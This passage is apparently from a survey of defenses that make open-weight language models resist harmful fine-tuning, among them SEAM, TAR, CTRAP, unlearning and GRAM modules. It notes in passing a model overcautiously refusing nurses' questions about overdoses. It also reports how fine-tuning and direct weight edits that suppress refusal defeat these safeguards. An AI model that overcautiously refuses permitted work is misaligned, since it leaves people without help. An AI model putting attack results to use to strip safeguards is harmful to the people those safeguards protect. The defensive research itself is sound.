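### Why developers need separability too

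Separability also helps developers, because they can correct a bad behavior cleanly only if it is separable. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful responses, they also made the models less likely to become harmful by accident. These are harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, after fine-tuning on harmless instructions:

| Model | Not pruned | Pruned first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
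| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

The benefit was smallest in the largest model. Pruning also protects against accidents more than misuse, because a little fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of what pruning had removed.

Developers therefore want bad behaviors to be easy to remove and good ones to be hard, but they don't always know which is which when they release a model. For example, a model might refuse to discuss drug overdoses with nurses. If its refusals are very hard to change, a hospital can't fix this. The developer could keep an unprotected copy, correct it and release the new version, but this wouldn't help anyone who had already built a product on the old one.

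The conflict is less severe if a defense makes only certain changes difficult. Researchers have tried several designs, which differ in how much they interfere with later corrections.

### Tying safety to general ability

One approach is to make a model self-destruct, so that training it to be harmful also ruins its other abilities. Wang and colleagues' version, SEAM, uses the gradients behind GradSim. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. SEAM minimizes

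−loss on harmful answers + α × loss on refusals + β × cosine of the angle between g_h and g_b.

The last term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so a step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss is g_h = (3, 4) and the gradient of the ordinary loss is g_b = (−5, 0), whose dot product is −15. Fine-tuning on harmful answers changes the weights by −0.01 × g_h, which lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.15.

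Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful examples at five strengths. The table shows three of them, with a classifier's harmfulness score and the average score on four benchmarks:

| Harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness, original | Benchmarks, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | Benchmarks, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Weakest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
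| Middle | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Strongest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the strongest setting, SEAM's harmfulness is zero because the model writes gibberish. The gradient term seems to cause this collapse. When the researchers made β a hundred times smaller, harmfulness reached 67.5% in one of the stronger attacks and the benchmark average stayed at 47.3%.

The protection lowered performance in ordinary use by less than a point for Llama-2-7B but by more for some newer models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose average fell from 61.5% to 55.2%. Fine-tuning could still correct some of a protected model's behavior. After training on sensitive but harmless requests, the protected Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts instead of 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones.

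It is less clear which corrections would trigger the collapse. In another test, Wang and colleagues built the defense using seven categories of harm, and the model also collapsed after strong fine-tuning on the other seven. This broader coverage is good for security, but a developer can't be sure how far it extends beyond the examples used to build the defense.

SEAM's results are also weaker on models other than Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its benchmark average stays above 30%. No attack in their main set compromised Llama-2-7B. But at one attack strength, Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with a benchmark average of 40.4%, and at another, Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% with an average of 35.5%. Both were still far less harmful than their unprotected versions.

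SEAM's most serious weakness is that it protects only against further training. A direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusal succeeded 98% of the time against the protected Llama-2-7B and 99% of the time against the original. Extra training on more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36%. SEAM therefore doesn't seem to make refusal depend on general ability. It makes removing refusal through further training destructive, but leaves refusal about as separable as before by a direct edit.

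Related defenses have done poorly in independent tests. SDD (2025) trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this training should damage its ability to follow instructions. CTRAP (2026) simulates a step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. Zloczower and colleagues tested these and four other defenses on four models, and harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale.

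With CTRAP on one model, Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while average benchmark accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a real loss but probably too small to deter anyone. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, SDD made almost no difference to harmfulness after malicious tampering.

The rise in all 72 runs is less decisive than it sounds, because the smallest was only 0.022 and each run used a single random seed. Zloczower and colleagues didn't test SEAM. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, models trained for up to 200 times as many steps, at much lower learning rates, either stayed below the 10% threshold or collapsed, but nobody seems to have checked this independently.

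### Making removal hard to reverse

Other defenses try to prevent further training from restoring unwanted behavior or knowledge after it has been removed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model to resist simulated attacks. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to about 18%. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

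Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied why removals reverse so easily. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. In their main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, which a model often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. The retrained model got about half of them right. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on these pictures to about the same level, so they appeared to have worked.

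The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the retain set alone. The retrained model's accuracy on the airplanes stayed at about 50%, but some of the unlearned models' accuracy rose to nearly 100% without any further training on the forgotten pictures, so the information must still have been in their weights.

Unlearning resisted this relearning better when it had moved the weights further, and methods that moved them only a little were easy to reverse. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried moving the weights as far as possible. One of their methods adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Another trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but TAR added no resistance in this setting.

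The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on new images. We should expect this from the editing experiments, where limiting the size of a change to the weights reduced the damage. A large change makes forgetting more durable but puts other abilities at risk. Wybitul and colleagues' results with a small language model support this, since WDR, which also pushes the weights away from their original values, did far more damage than RMU.

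The main objection to this approach is that image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models. Siddiqui and colleagues chose classifiers partly because a forget set of 500 pictures has an exact boundary, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon overlaps with ordinary chemistry. The distance the weights move may also be more a sign of thorough forgetting than its cause, since their third new method moved the weights less and resisted relearning less well, even though it put a clear barrier between the old and new models.

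Some defenses aim to protect refusal in the same lasting way, and they can also reduce a model's capabilities. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, a method called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, the best result of any defense they tested. But the protected model's average benchmark accuracy was 42.5% before any attack, compared with 66.4% for the unprotected model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out or removable

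A developer can avoid having to remove dangerous knowledge by never teaching it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering it out of the training data as a safeguard for downloadable models. But the same knowledge often has good uses. Virology, for example, helps people make vaccines as well as weapons. With filtering, a developer who wants to offer both a restricted and an unrestricted model has to train two.

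Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get several versions of a model from one training run. Their method, GRAM, is a form of gradient routing that adds a small module to every MLP layer for each restricted subject. Every batch of virology text, for example, updates the virology module, but only some of these batches update the rest of the network. During training on ordinary text, a random module is sometimes switched on so that the network learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch off any module to remove its subject from the model.

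Roland and colleagues score a model on each kind of text by the fraction of an ordinary model's full training needed to predict that text equally well. A score of 1 means that the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0 is ideal for a removed topic. In an experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on ordinary topics and 0.95 on restricted topics whose modules were on. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.65.

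They then trained models with 800 million parameters on real text, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and the knowledge it removed was harder to restore than knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap on removed subjects grew with model size, while the loss on retained subjects stayed small. Producing five versions took a fifth of the training compute that filtering would need.

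Performance in ordinary use drops slightly. A score of 0.94 is equivalent to losing 6% of the training, and in a test with up to 20 restricted topics, the score on ordinary stories was about 0.88. A developer also has to decide what to restrict before training starts and label at least some of the data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token, by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

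A removed subject isn't completely gone, though. A score of 0.61 means that the model still predicts those stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training, presumably because all children's stories share a lot. To test whether the removed knowledge would return, Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens of text per subject. Someone with enough dangerous text can teach its contents to almost any model, and Roland and colleagues expect that even a model trained on filtered data would partly recover with much more text than they used.

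Neither filtering nor GRAM protects refusal, and both work best when the danger comes from a recognizable body of text. The ability to deceive people, for example, would be hard to filter out because a model could learn it from novels, news and history. When the knowledge does fit in a module, making the protection durable conflicts much less with correcting mistakes than it does in the other designs. The developer can release the weights without the virology module, keep the module for trusted users, and retrain it if it contains mistakes.
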